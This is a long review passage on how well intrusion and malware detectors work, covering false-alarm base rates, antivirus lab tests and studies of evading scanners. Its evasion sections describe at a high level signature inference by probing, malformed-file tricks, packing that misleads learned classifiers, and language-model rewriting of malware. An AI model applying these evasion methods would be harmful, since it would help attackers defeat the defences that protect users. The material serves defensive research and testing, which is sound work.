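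*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tests Axelsson's prediction more directly. Volunteers at a US university, many of them students, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant places in a short time. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false; for the other, 86%. The second group took about 40% longer and escalated many more false alarms, so the median precision of their decisions was 33%, against 80% in the first group. But they did not catch significantly fewer of the real attacks; the median participant caught 86%, against 83% in the first group.

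This is evidence against the idea that people soon stop responding, at least over an hour in which 86% of alarms are false. Staff who see thousands of alarms a day for years may behave differently. Results also varied widely between individuals, and the second group's mean was lower (69% against 78%), so a larger study might have found a real drop.

Experienced staff can also judge an alarm correctly without identifying its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed six cases from a European security operations centre to 12 of its analysts. The analysts judged correctly whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause.

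### Whether Axelsson was too pessimistic

Axelsson called the probabilities in the example subjective. Some systems already came close to the required performance in published tests, including the best one in the DARPA evaluation. But all the anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

The base rate also depends on where the detector is used. Suppose a filter checks only email attachments from unknown senders, and 1 in 100 is malicious. With 70% detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision is 88%, compared with 1.4% for the same detector in Axelsson's example.

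Defenders can also reduce the number of alarms by grouping those with a common cause. A break-in at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which an analyst could treat as a single case. Grouping saves work, but it raises precision only if false alarms merge more readily than real ones. It can also discard evidence. The centre's monitoring tool combined alerts about scans of many computers into one summary and dropped the list of targets. Yang and colleagues had to recover the list from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

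### Adding a second check

A second detector can examine only the items that the first one flags. In the third row of the table, the first detector raises 2 real alarms and 100 false ones a day. A second detector might confirm 90% of real alarms and have a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless events in general. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it confirms an average of 1.8 real alarms and 1 false alarm a day. Precision rises from 2% to 64% (1.8 / 2.8), but the detection rate falls from 100% to 90%.

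In practice the two detectors' mistakes are likely to be related, because a harmless event that triggers one detector often triggers another. If the second detector confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms, 20 remain each day and precision is 1.8 / 21.8, or about 8%. That is four times the precision of the first detector alone, but most of the improvement that independent mistakes would give is lost.

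Antivirus products share mistakes. In the AV-Comparatives test, 15 of the 20 products flagged a harmless package listed as "Thinkgrinder". Some of those products share an engine, and counting each engine once leaves eight. AV-Comparatives also complains that some vendors assume a file is malicious because other vendors detect it. Agreement between scanners is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

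A second check is more useful if it relies on different information. Many products look up a suspicious file in an online list of known harmless programs, and AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can be more frequent when a computer is offline and can't reach the list. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, Roelofs and colleagues (2024) used a model that combined many weak alerts. It found all 592 attacks in their evaluation, with 2 false alarms. Such a model can only find attacks that set off at least one of the underlying alerts, and 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied could not be detected from the network alerts.

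*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats earlier research's objection that filtering alerts after they are raised is an "end of pipe" solution that leaves the imprecise rules in place. Still, a good second check lets the defender keep a first detector so sensitive that it would otherwise produce more alerts than people could handle.

### Blocking automatically

If a detector blocks things without alerting anyone, nobody gets tired of its false alarms, and whether it should block depends on the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a missed attack does harm L and wrongly blocking something harmless does harm C, such as a broken computer or an AI system refusing a legitimate request. Blocking is worthwhile if precision / (1 − precision) is greater than C / L. At a precision of 2%, a missed attack has to do more than 49 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

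Some blocks can be automated despite false alarms because a mistaken one does little harm. From 2020 the supercomputing centre automatically blocked the network addresses behind certain alerts, which dealt with 44.9% of all alerts. According to figures from Yang and colleagues, about 39% of the alerts handled this way were benign triggers, some of them scans by security companies. Staff still had about 13,800 alerts a day to handle.

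Deleting files or shutting down systems is riskier, and Alahmadi and colleagues report that most operations centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business. Security staff at the US retailer Target, for example, had switched off their new detection tool's automatic malware deletion before attackers stole customers' credit card data in 2013. When the tool raised an alarm about the attackers' malware, a team in Bangalore alerted colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

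## Laboratory tests on recently collected malware

Cohen's theorem doesn't give a miss rate, so testing labs, universities and security companies have tried to measure miss rates on recently collected malware. The detection rates they report for "new" malware range from under 5% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in test methods, though the products also differ.

### Three ways to test a scanner

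A retrospective test freezes a scanner's signatures on one date and scans malware first seen after that date. The scanner's makers had never seen these files, so it can detect one only if an existing family signature, heuristic rule or learned model covers it. This makes it the best test of how well a scanner detects unknown malware. But customers get updates many times a day, so the result understates how much of the same malware the product would detect a few days later.

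In a repeated scan, the tester scans the same files every day or every week while keeping the antivirus products updated. This shows when each product starts to flag each file, which gives an estimate of the detection lag. Testers measure the lag from when they obtain the file, which may already have been in circulation for some time. Many use VirusTotal, a website that scans an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus products at once. This is cheap and quick, but the versions on VirusTotal differ from the ones people install.

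The third method is to install the complete product on an ordinary PC with an internet connection, run the malware and check whether it has changed the system. This method comes closest to a customer's experience, but any part of the product may have stopped the malware, so a good score is weak evidence about the signatures.

### Frozen signatures

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) covers 20 products whose signatures the lab froze on 10 February 2010. The products then scanned 27,271 malicious files that first appeared over the next eight days. They detected 43% of the files on average, ranging from 11% for Kingsoft to 63% for TrustPort and Panda.

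Most of the products ran at their most sensitive settings, so customers with default settings may have had less protection. On the other hand, the lab only scanned the files, without running them or letting the products contact their vendors' servers.

Products with the same detection rate differed greatly in false alarms. TrustPort raised 9 false alarms on the lab's harmless files, and Panda raised 47. eScan and K7 both detected 50% of the malware, but eScan raised 1 false alarm and K7 raised 193.

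The lab tried to use only malware that nobody had seen before 10 February, and checked this against vendors' shared data on what their customers encounter. Some vendors had seen certain files months or years before they appeared in other vendors' records. Unless the lab removed every such file, part of a product's high score may reflect its vendor's better malware collection rather than better heuristics.

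Virus Bulletin (2010), a magazine that tests antivirus products, collected its samples in four weekly batches, three from the weeks before vendors had to submit their products and one from the week after. The first three batches show how quickly a vendor deals with malware it could have obtained, and the fourth is a small retrospective test.

### How detection changes with the age of the malware

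In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian tested ten antivirus engines (the scanning components of antivirus products) on 7,220 samples collected over the year to November 2007. They updated the signatures the day after collection ended. Vendors therefore had at least a day to react to even the newest sample, so this was not a retrospective test. The table gives detection rates for samples collected in the last three months, month and week.

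| Engine | Last 3 months | Last month | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| Trend Micro | 79.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Symantec | 60.8% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Average of all ten engines | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| All ten engines combined | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Because the periods overlap, with the last three months including the last week, the difference between old and new malware is larger than the table shows. An average engine detected 83% of the whole year's samples, but only 52% of those from the most recent day.

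The figures for the newest malware rest on few samples. The collection grew by about 20 samples a day, so the last week would have had about 140. The small samples may be why Symantec and Trend Micro appear to do slightly better on the last week's malware than on the last month's.

In the bottom row, a file counts as detected if at least one of the ten engines flagged it. By that standard, the engines caught 98% of the year's samples and 88% of the last day's. The engines evidently missed different files, but not independently. About 1 in 18 of the last week's samples escaped all ten engines, compared with the 1 in 18,000 or so expected if their misses had been unrelated. Some malware is hard for every engine, and adding more engines does little to catch it. Adding a second engine raised detection of the last week's samples by 18 percentage points, while adding a tenth raised it by 0.4.

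Combining engines this way also combines their false alarms. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password recovery tools, that at least one engine had flagged. Requiring two engines to agree cleared 7 of the 12 and lowered detection on the full malware collection from 97.7% to 96.3%. Requiring four cleared all 12 and lowered detection to 93.9%. These are small losses in detection for the number of false alarms removed. But the 12 files were chosen because they had triggered false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use.

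The researchers measured the detection lag by searching a year of McAfee's weekly signature files for the first that caught each sample. McAfee eventually caught 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, on average about 48 days after they were collected. This figure comes from one product, though the paper's abstract presents it as the lag of "an antivirus engine". The average also excludes the 2,073 samples that McAfee had still not caught, which would have made it longer.

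The CloudAV system sent new programs to a central server for scanning. The server kept a copy of each program and could scan it again after every signature update. Rescanning doesn't shorten the lag, but it lets administrators find the computers that ran the malware in the meantime.

### Scanning the same files repeatedly

In 2010 the security company Cyveillance tested 13 popular antivirus products over 30 days. According to Michael Stevens, in *Signature Based Anti-Virus Test Results*, the average product detected 18.9% of the malware at first, 45.7% by day 8, 56.6% by day 15, 60.3% by day 22 and 61.7% after 30 days. The detection rate had almost stopped rising by then. The average product still had no signature for more than a third of the files, and seemed likely to add few of the missing signatures soon.

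Antivirus companies objected. In The Register's *Anti-virus defences even shakier than feared*, Luis Corrons of Panda complained that Cyveillance had tested only static signatures, "the very first technology ever implemented in an antivirus", and had ignored behavioural and cloud-based detection. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that antivirus products fail to protect people, but the same limitation makes the figures more useful for judging what signatures alone can do.

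David Harley of ESET, whose product was in the test, objected that 1,708 samples were too few when antivirus labs see tens of thousands of malicious files a day. But if the samples were a random selection, 1,708 would be enough to estimate a rate of 19% to within about two percentage points, however many files there were in total. Harley's stronger objection was that Cyveillance had not shown that it had weighted the samples by how widespread each one was. Without such weighting, a file that attacks a million people counts the same as one that attacks ten.

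A critic quoted in iTnews' *Antivirus programs only detect 18% of zero-day malware* pointed out that Cyveillance had kept only files that three antivirus companies detected. A harmless file that three scanners wrongly flagged would stay in the test, and scanners that correctly ignored it would lose points. But the rule also removed genuine malware that almost every product missed, which would have made the products look better than they were. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

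Damballa, another security company, ran a similar test in 2014 with four leading products. CIO's *'Zero days' last up to six months for some malware* reports that the products missed 70% of the malware an hour after Damballa received it, 34% after a day, 28% after a week and 7% after a month. They took six months to detect all of it.

Damballa sells a service that looks for suspicious activity from malware that antivirus has missed, so it stood to benefit from finding a long lag. Its samples probably favoured that result too. According to Softpedia, corporate customers had sent in the files for review, and people tend to send in files their antivirus has not already dealt with. The final figure of 100% is also odd, given that Cyveillance's curve levelled off near 62% and McAfee did not catch 29% of the CloudAV samples within the year. Damballa may have counted a file as malware only if a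 product eventually flagged it, which would guarantee 100%.

Brian Foster, Damballa's chief technology officer, attributed the rise during the first week to vendors exchanging samples. Damballa did not send its files to antivirus companies, but some customers did, and the companies shared what they learned with one another. If he is right, the lag depends on how soon somebody finds the file by other means and reports it.

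### The dispute over VirusTotal

The best-known low figure comes from Imperva's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012). Imperva, which sells security for company applications and databases, gathered 82 malicious files with students from the Technion, an Israeli university. They found the files by following attackers to where they stored their tools, searching Google for suspicious file names and browsing hacker forums, mostly Russian. VirusTotal then scanned the files with about 40 products every week for six weeks. The summary puts the initial detection rate for a newly created virus at "less than 5%".

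The rest of the study doesn't support this figure. Imperva reports that 12 files were each flagged by fewer than 25% of the products on their first scan. If that count covers all 82 files, at least a quarter of the products flagged each of the other 70, and the average initial detection rate must have been at least 21%. Imperva followed one file daily, a trojan from a large email campaign, and its detection rate rose from about 30% to almost 80% within a week. The press release, Imperva's *Antivirus solutions in study unable to detect newly created viruses* (2012), instead states that fewer than 5% of the products could initially detect previously uncatalogued viruses. That claim is about the share of products, not files, so it could be true even if the average product detected many of the files.

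None of the 12 least-detected files came close to 50% detection in later scans. All 82 files were recompiled versions of known malware families, so the products were missing variants rather than new kinds of malware.

Rik Ferguson of Trend Micro, an antivirus company, argued in IT Pro's *Imperva anti-virus study "flawed", claims IT security expert* that products should be tested against threats delivered as a victim would receive them, attached to a real email or downloaded from a real web address. Scanning a folder of files gives the product no chance to block the email or the website. Tal Be'ery of Imperva replied that Ferguson's argument assumes an attacker who sends one campaign to many targets, and that new threats would often get through even with every defence switched on. Imperva had not tested the second claim.

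VirusTotal warns against using its results to compare antivirus products. It runs command-line versions that don't behave quite like the desktop ones, which would tend to lower detection. Some are set up for company gateways, where vendors can use more aggressive heuristics, and this would tend to raise detection. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* adds that VirusTotal's scanners often have no connection to the vendors' cloud services, so a product may miss a file there that it would catch on a customer's PC.

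These problems can't fully explain Imperva's low figures, because a university team got very different results from the same website a few months later. For *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) collected 2,185 malicious files between November 2012 and March 2013 and had up to 46 engines on VirusTotal scan them every day. Over the whole period, the engines flagged the files in 92% of the scans.

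The two studies probably got different results because they tested different kinds of malware. Gashi and colleagues collected theirs with decoy servers that imitated well-known vulnerabilities. Such servers mostly catch attacks that try every computer they can find on the internet, and vendors can easily collect those too. Imperva looked for files that were not in anyone's database. The 92% figure also includes up to 135 daily scans of the same file, so the first day, when detection is hardest, has very little effect on it.

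Repeated scans also showed that an engine can stop detecting malware it used to catch. Gashi and colleagues recorded a regression whenever an engine failed to flag a file that it had flagged the day before. Trend Micro's HouseCall regressed on 537 of the 2,185 files and Symantec on 99, while several other engines, such as Comodo and AVG, never regressed. The researchers suggest that a vendor may have withdrawn a signature because it caused false alarms, or replaced several narrow signatures with a broader one that missed some of the old files.

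### Complete products on a running computer

Recent tests of complete products give much higher figures. In the March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, the 20 products stopped an average of 99.79% of the malware. The lab scanned each file without an internet connection and then with one, and ran any file that a product had still not flagged. The average detection rate was 91.2% offline and 96.8% online. When the lab ran the files that had got past both scans, the products stopped about 93% of them.

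Some products depended heavily on the later steps. Panda detected 56.1% of the files offline, 88.2% online and 99.17% by the final step, while Bitdefender detected 97.6% both offline and online. The offline figures also include detections by methods other than signatures.

The lab stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to respond to even the newest ones. It also chose recent malware that was widespread among users. The test became harder when the lab removed files that every product had detected, starting with the oldest, from an initial set of slightly more than 10,000 samples.

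AV-TEST, another lab, tests newer threats separately. Its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) found that 16 consumer products stopped an average of 99.9% of 224 "0-day malware attacks" in May and June 2026. The products ran with all their components on, and the malware arrived from websites and emails. The products averaged 100% on 11,772 widespread samples discovered in the previous four weeks. The average product wrongly flagged only 2 of 1,223,746 harmless files, or about 1 in 600,000, so it did not get these scores by flagging everything unfamiliar.

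The 224 attacks are the best recent evidence that complete products can stop fresh malware, but a product that missed 1% of such attacks would still have about a 10% chance of stopping all 224. The lab can also test only the attacks it finds, so its sample is unlikely to include a campaign against a single company.

KAIST CSRC, the cybersecurity research centre of a South Korean university, got much lower figures. Each quarter from July 2024 to December 2025, it tested nine consumer products on a random selection of malware collected over three months from its own sources and from malware databases. Each product was installed on a separate PC, which automatically downloaded the files and ran them. The centre chose the nine products at random from 20 and doesn't name them.

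Detection at the download stage rose from around 50% in 2024 to an average of over 70% in 2025. It reached about 90% for ransomware and other executable programs but stayed at roughly 50% for malicious documents. Detection when the malware ran was less than half as high overall, and for four of the nine products it fell to 10–20% in some periods. The researchers suspect that vendors make behavioural detection cautious to avoid false alarms.

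The last result is hard to reconcile with AV-Comparatives' finding that products stopped 93% of the remaining files when they ran. KAIST CSRC doesn't specify whether its execution rate is a share of all the malware or only of what got past the download stage, so readers can't work out how much the products stopped in total. The choice of malware must also affect the results. AV-Comparatives favours widespread malware and excludes files that don't work on an up-to-date version of Windows. KAIST CSRC doesn't mention checking for such files, and behavioural detection can't catch a file that does nothing when it runs.

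Small details of the set-up can also distort a test like this. One product in the KAIST test checked a download only if it arrived in the Downloads folder through Windows' own file manager. The researchers' automatic downloader didn't put files there in the first quarter, so they had to discard that product's result.

### How 20% and 99% can both be accurate

The age of the malware accounts for part of the gap. In Damballa's test, four products' detection rate on the same files rose from 30% to 93% within a month. A lab that tests a month after it stops collecting malware will give high scores to products that would have done badly on the first day. The choice of components tested explains another part, since Panda's 56% and 99% come from the same test, using the same product and files.

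Differences in prevalence alone can produce the whole gap between the share of new files a scanner detects and the share of attacks it stops. Suppose a lab collects 1,000 new malicious files. Ten of them account for 99% of all attacks, and the other 990 split the remaining 1% equally. A scanner that detects those ten and 190 of the others detects 20% of the files but stops 99.2% of the attacks.

Real collections are probably lopsided in a similar way. AV-Comparatives has reported receiving up to 300,000 new samples a day, most of them either variants of the same malware with different hashes or unsuitable for testing. The lab therefore groups variants before it picks its samples. A tester who counted every hash separately could get a much higher or lower detection rate from the same collection, depending on whether the product recognised the most common family.

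The right figure depends on who is using it. AV-Comparatives (2015) experimented with weighting each missed sample by how many customers had encountered it, using Microsoft's global data. It reasoned that malware aimed at a specific company is less of a risk to the general population. The weighted score suits home users, who mostly encounter widespread malware. It is close to useless for a company targeted by its own attackers, because the weighting reduces the influence of the files that matter to that company.

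Commercial interests were involved in both the low and the high figures. Cyveillance, Imperva and Damballa, which published the low ones, were security companies arguing that antivirus was not enough. AV-Comparatives, which published some of the high ones, lets vendors dispute individual samples and agreed to some vendors' requests about which of their products to test. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but each side chose the malware and test conditions that suited the question it was asking.

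Somebody had already found every file in these tests, through a decoy server, a customer's report or a search of a hacker forum. Malware that nobody has noticed can't be in a test set, and it is also the malware most likely to have no signature. Changing the test conditions or reweighting the samples can't fix this. The detection rate for all new malware is therefore probably lower than even a fair sample of collected files would suggest.

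## Experiments that disguise known malware

A scanner may miss a newly collected file because it has no signature for anything like it, or because the file is disguised so that an existing signature doesn't match. To separate these causes, researchers take malware that a scanner already detects, change how it looks without changing what it does, and scan it again. Any drop in detection must come from the changed appearance.

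The researchers choose the disguise, so the miss rates they report don't measure how often real attackers use it. Most of these experiments also scan the files without running them on a protected computer, where behaviour monitoring or a reputation check might still have stopped the malware.

### Simple changes to eight viruses

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) started with eight viruses written in Visual Basic. Scanners from Norton, McAfee and Sophos detected all eight in their original form. The researchers then changed the viruses in four ways: renaming variables, inserting instructions that have no effect, storing the instructions in a different order, and encoding part of the program so that it decodes itself when it runs. They varied the details at random to produce between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus.

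On average, the scanners missed far more of the reordered and encoded variants than of the other two kinds. Encoding is hard to handle because a scanner has to decode or emulate the program. Reordering should have been easier. The altered program uses jumps to execute its instructions in the original order, and a scanner could recover that order by following the jumps. Norton handled reordering well, but the researchers concluded from the overall results that antivirus tools relied on the false assumption that a program executes its instructions in the order the file stores them. Some signatures even failed when a single capital letter became lower-case, although Visual Basic ignores case.

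### Inferring a signature from a scanner's answers

Cohen's attacker had to know which line the detector looked for. Christodorescu and Jha showed that an attacker can learn this from the scanner's alarms alone. They hid different parts of a virus and noted when the alarm stopped, to find the lines the signature depended on. The number of scans grows roughly as k × log n, where k is the number of lines in the signature and n the number in the virus. Doubling the length of the virus adds about one scan for each line of the signature.

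The method recovered many signatures, some a single line long. When the researchers typed their results into the paper, the antivirus program on one author's computer identified the document as infected and quarantined it.

The published results cover four viruses and three scanners, or twelve combinations. In five of these, the signature seemed to cover the whole virus, and the scanner missed between 75% and 100% of the variants. In the other seven, the signature covered between 3% and 41% of the virus, and the miss rate ranged from 5% to 85%. Shorter signatures generally survived more changes, but not reliably, because a short signature helps only if the disguise leaves that part of the program unchanged. Norton's signature for a virus called Lucky2 was one line, and Norton still missed 85% of the variants.

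A vendor can't easily prevent this kind of probing when anyone can buy the product. Criminals have also paid for services that privately scan malware with many products at once.

### Files that a scanner reads incorrectly

Malware can also escape a scanner that has a signature for its exact code. Before a scanner can check a file against its signatures, it has to work out the file's type and where the program code is. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, looked for cases where a scanner does this differently from the software that opens the file. They changed only the information that describes the file's type and structure, leaving the malicious code intact.

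Jana and Shmatikov found 45 such weaknesses and tested them on 36 scanners through VirusTotal, using five very simple test viruses. A weakness counted only if the scanner detected the original file but missed the altered one, and the intended application could still open the altered file. Every scanner had some weaknesses. Jana and Shmatikov write that some of their methods defeated all 36 scanners, but their results table lists at most 35 for any one method. Three weaknesses affected at least 29 scanners, but more than half affected five or fewer, so a second product would often have caught the file.

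Fixing one weakness is easy, but a scanner on a mail server would need to read every file exactly as each recipient's software does, including that software's bugs. It can't simply block badly formed files either, because up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation depart from the official format in some way, according to earlier research that Jana and Shmatikov cite.

Scanning on the recipient's computer solves part of the problem. ClamAV missed a virus inside a malformed archive but caught it once the user extracted the file. It still missed an infected Word document when the user opened it. Software that monitors the computer's memory for malicious behaviour doesn't depend on reading the file correctly, and the VirusTotal tests did not measure it.

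### Whether polymorphic code has anything in common

A polymorphic program has to unscramble itself, so defenders hoped that all unscrambling routines would share some recognisable feature. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) looked for such a feature in shellcode, the short programs that attackers inject through a software flaw. They generated 10,000 samples with each of six polymorphic engines and scored how much the routines varied. Scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, where 1 means as varied as random bytes. The two weakest engines left large fixed blocks in every sample, which a signature could match, but the blocks differed between engines, so a signature for one engine would not catch another's output.

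Song and colleagues then searched for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby memory, as an unscrambling routine must. After several weeks they had found about two million, with no sign that the supply was running out. The sequences had no distinctive mix of bytes, and the researchers concluded that defenders would do better to model normal content than malicious content.

This is good evidence that no short list of strings will cover polymorphic code in general, but weaker evidence that no statistical model could. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible ten-byte sequences, so two million is a tiny sample, and many of those found may be useless for unscrambling. The study also didn't test any antivirus products. An emulator of the kind Nachenberg described doesn't need to recognise the unscrambling routine, because it runs the routine.

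### Learning to detect packing

Learned classifiers were supposed to detect disguised malware better than signatures, since they weigh thousands of features instead of looking for one string. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) tested this on packed programs.

The researchers collected 50,724 Windows programs from real use: 4,396 harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They kept a program only if three sources agreed on whether it was malicious. They then repacked the collection with nine widely available packers and an encryption tool of their own, which brought the total to 392,168 files. About 95% of the repacked programs still behaved like the originals. For each file, they extracted 56,543 features without running it, such as byte sequences, section sizes and the names of imported functions. Their main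 classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Other types of model gave similar results.

The table shows how the errors depended on the packing in the training data.

| Training files | Test files | False alarm rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Same kinds | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Packed harmless | 23.4% | – |
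| Eight packers | A ninth packer, Petite | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Eight packers | A ninth packer, kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |
| Nine packers, applied in the laboratory | Packed programs from real use | 7.3% | 41.8% |

The first classifier performed well until it was tested on packed harmless software, which raised its false alarm rate ninefold. Another experiment helped explain why. The researchers used four packers for all the harmless training files and the other five for all the malicious ones, then swapped the packers in the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on which packers were in which group, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The classifier had learned to label files by their packer, so it mislabeled most of them after the swap.

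Training on a balanced mixture of packers helped a good deal, but the improvement did not always carry over to a packer left out of training. The false alarm rate on the excluded packer stayed below 18% for six of the nine packers, but was 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. The classifier relied on remnants of the original file that most packers preserve and that harmless programs contain more often than malware does. The packer kkrunchy removes one such remnant, the version information, so harmless programs packed with it lost a feature that had counted in their favour.

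With packed programs from real use, the main error was missed malware. The researchers could identify the packer for only 9,448 of the 46,328 packed programs, and they note that malware authors often prefer custom packers. Testing only with well-known packers may therefore make a classifier look better than it is. The main errors in the two experiments were also opposite, so a vendor can't assume that an unfamiliar disguise will at least raise an alarm.

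The researchers' own encryption tool removed almost everything a classifier could use. Accuracy was still 73%, because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger and encryption did not hide a file's size. When the researchers excluded file size and a related measure of randomness, then selected the remaining features again, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

### Why a proxy for malice is costly

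Training adjusts a classifier until its answers match the labels on the training files. If almost all the malicious files are packed and almost none of the harmless ones are, checking for packing gives the right answer for nearly every file and is much easier than working out what a program does. The classifier then learns a proxy for malice, a feature that accompanies malice in the training data but doesn't make a program malicious. Ordinary test scores won't reveal the problem if the test files have the same bias.

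Packing is a poor sign of malware because much legitimate software is packed too, often to protect trade secrets or prevent unlicensed copying. In one security vendor's data from 2015 to 2018, about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of harmless ones were packed. Suppose 1 program in 1,000 is malicious and a detector flags every packed program. At those rates, only about 0.15% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 0.1% if it flagged programs at random.

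Commercial products seem to have had this problem. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines that used machine learning to analyze files without running them. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs, depending on the engine and the packer. In each case, the share of malicious programs flagged was within two percentage points of the share of harmless ones, so the verdicts on these files were almost useless for telling the two apart.

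These figures probably overstate the false alarms that customers would have seen. The researchers had packed the harmless programs themselves, so the files lacked the reputation that a complete antivirus product can look up for widely used commercial software. But the false alarms can spread to other classifiers, because many researchers use VirusTotal's verdicts to label their training data. A harmless packed program that several engines flag then becomes a training example of malware.

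Attackers can also imitate the proxies a classifier relies on. Aghakhani and colleagues took 2,494 malicious programs that a carefully balanced classifier had detected and added fragments common in harmless software. The classifier no longer detected 2,483 of them. Another group had recently evaded an engine from the antivirus company Cylance in a similar way, by adding text from a computer game to known malware. Games often contain heavily disguised code to prevent cheating, so an engine that treats disguise as suspicious will flag many games unless it also learns to favour them.

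### Tests on newer detectors

Balancing the training data removes one proxy, but the classifier may still rely on another. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained two newer kinds of model on the collection from real use. Half of each training set was packed malware, and the harmless half ranged across the sets from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. To see which features mattered, they used a tool that approximates a classifier with a small decision tree.

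When all the harmless files were unpacked, the most important feature was usually a byte pattern that an ordinary compiler produces and packing tends to hide. When packed harmless files were included, the models relied mainly on fragments of the digital certificates that companies use to sign their software. The researchers counted 85–90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour, though that count depends on their own judgement of each feature. A certificate is a reasonable clue, but a few bytes from one don't prove that it is valid.

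Two other results look more encouraging. *PhantomCall* (2026), which developed a different disguise and used ordinary packing tools for comparison, reports that those tools got at most 3.76% of malware past two learned detectors. In *LFreeDA* (2025), a detector trained only on undisguised malware lost 1 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when the test malware had gone through an unfamiliar crypter. Neither result rules out that the detectors were using packing as a proxy for malware, because a detector that flags every packed file would also catch packed malware. One of the detectors in *PhantomCall* gave packed files its highest suspicion scores because packing had destroyed the structure it normally analyses.

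Detectors built on language models may depend less on how code looks. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested malicious Python packages after replacing the names in their code with random characters. Conventional learned classifiers lost between 7 and 23 percentage points of accuracy, while two detectors based on language models lost 2.5 and 6.2. The better of the two was the researchers' own system, which describes what the code does and then judges the description. But renaming is a mild disguise because, unlike packing, it leaves the instructions readable.

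Language models can also disguise malware. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an openly available model to rewrite the source code of ten malicious Windows programs, producing 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of them had a lower detection rate than the original. The average reduction was 31% for one simple program and 10–15% for three more complex ones, so most of the scanners that caught the originals still caught the variants. A person had to repair code that didn't compile, and some variants no longer worked as before. Stronger coding models would presumably need less help.

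Automatic tools can do much better against a single detector. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used several such tools to produce two sets of disguised malicious files, about 78,000 in total. They report that 98% of one set and 92% of the other evaded a classifier trained on EMBER, a standard research dataset from 2018. That classifier was already weak, having detected only 42% and 73% of the original malware in the two collections.

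Success against one detector also doesn't guarantee success against others. Košťál and Jureček cite a tool that evaded the EMBER classifier 54% of the time but commercial scanners on VirusTotal only 2% of the time on average. A newer tool evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time, according to its developers.

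## Measurements from computers in everyday use

In laboratory tests, the testers choose the malware and, in experiments on disguise, how to disguise it. Records from ordinary computers avoid this problem because they list the files people actually downloaded, but nobody knows for certain which of those files were malicious.

### Searching old download records

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past attacks that had used a zero-day vulnerability. They had two sets of records from Symantec customers. One listed about 300 million distinct program files, harmless and malicious, that people had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. The other listed 225 million detections by Symantec's antivirus between December 2009 and August 2011. The search worked backwards from the detections:

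1. They took a public list of flaws in Windows and Windows software, with the date on which each flaw became public.
2. They looked up which Symantec signatures detect malware that exploits each flaw.
3. They collected the hashes of all the files those signatures had caught.
4. They searched the download records for the earliest appearance of any of those files.

The study counted a flaw as a zero-day vulnerability if a file exploiting it appeared before the flaw became public. It found 18, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of about 8 months. Two of them first appear in the month the records begin, so they may have started earlier.

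Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 computers, and eight of those reached three or fewer. The other three attacks reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million.

The two largest figures are doubtful because the method assumes that every file a signature catches exploits the flaw. A worm's signature may also match earlier versions that did not yet contain the exploit. The figure of 450,000 combines five worms, including Conficker, which most accounts date to November 2008, a month after the flaw became public. This error is less likely for most of the smaller attacks, because their signatures targeted the exploit itself.

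The method can find an attack only if somebody later disclosed the flaw, Symantec wrote a signature for the malware, and the signature caught an identical copy of the early file. Symantec's analysts had already counted 43 zero-day vulnerabilities for the same years (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*), and the method found at most seven of them. Some of the missed attacks used polymorphic malware, so the early files had different hashes from the ones Symantec caught later. Others hid the exploit in a PDF or Word document, which the download records left out, or were aimed at so few organisations that none of the 11 million computers was a target. The count of eighteen is therefore a minimum, and the attacks that stayed hidden longest are the most likely to be missing.

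The 312 days measure how long attackers used a flaw before the public knew about it. An existing signature may have blocked some of the files during that time, so the figure is also not a detection lag like the 48 days in the CloudAV study.

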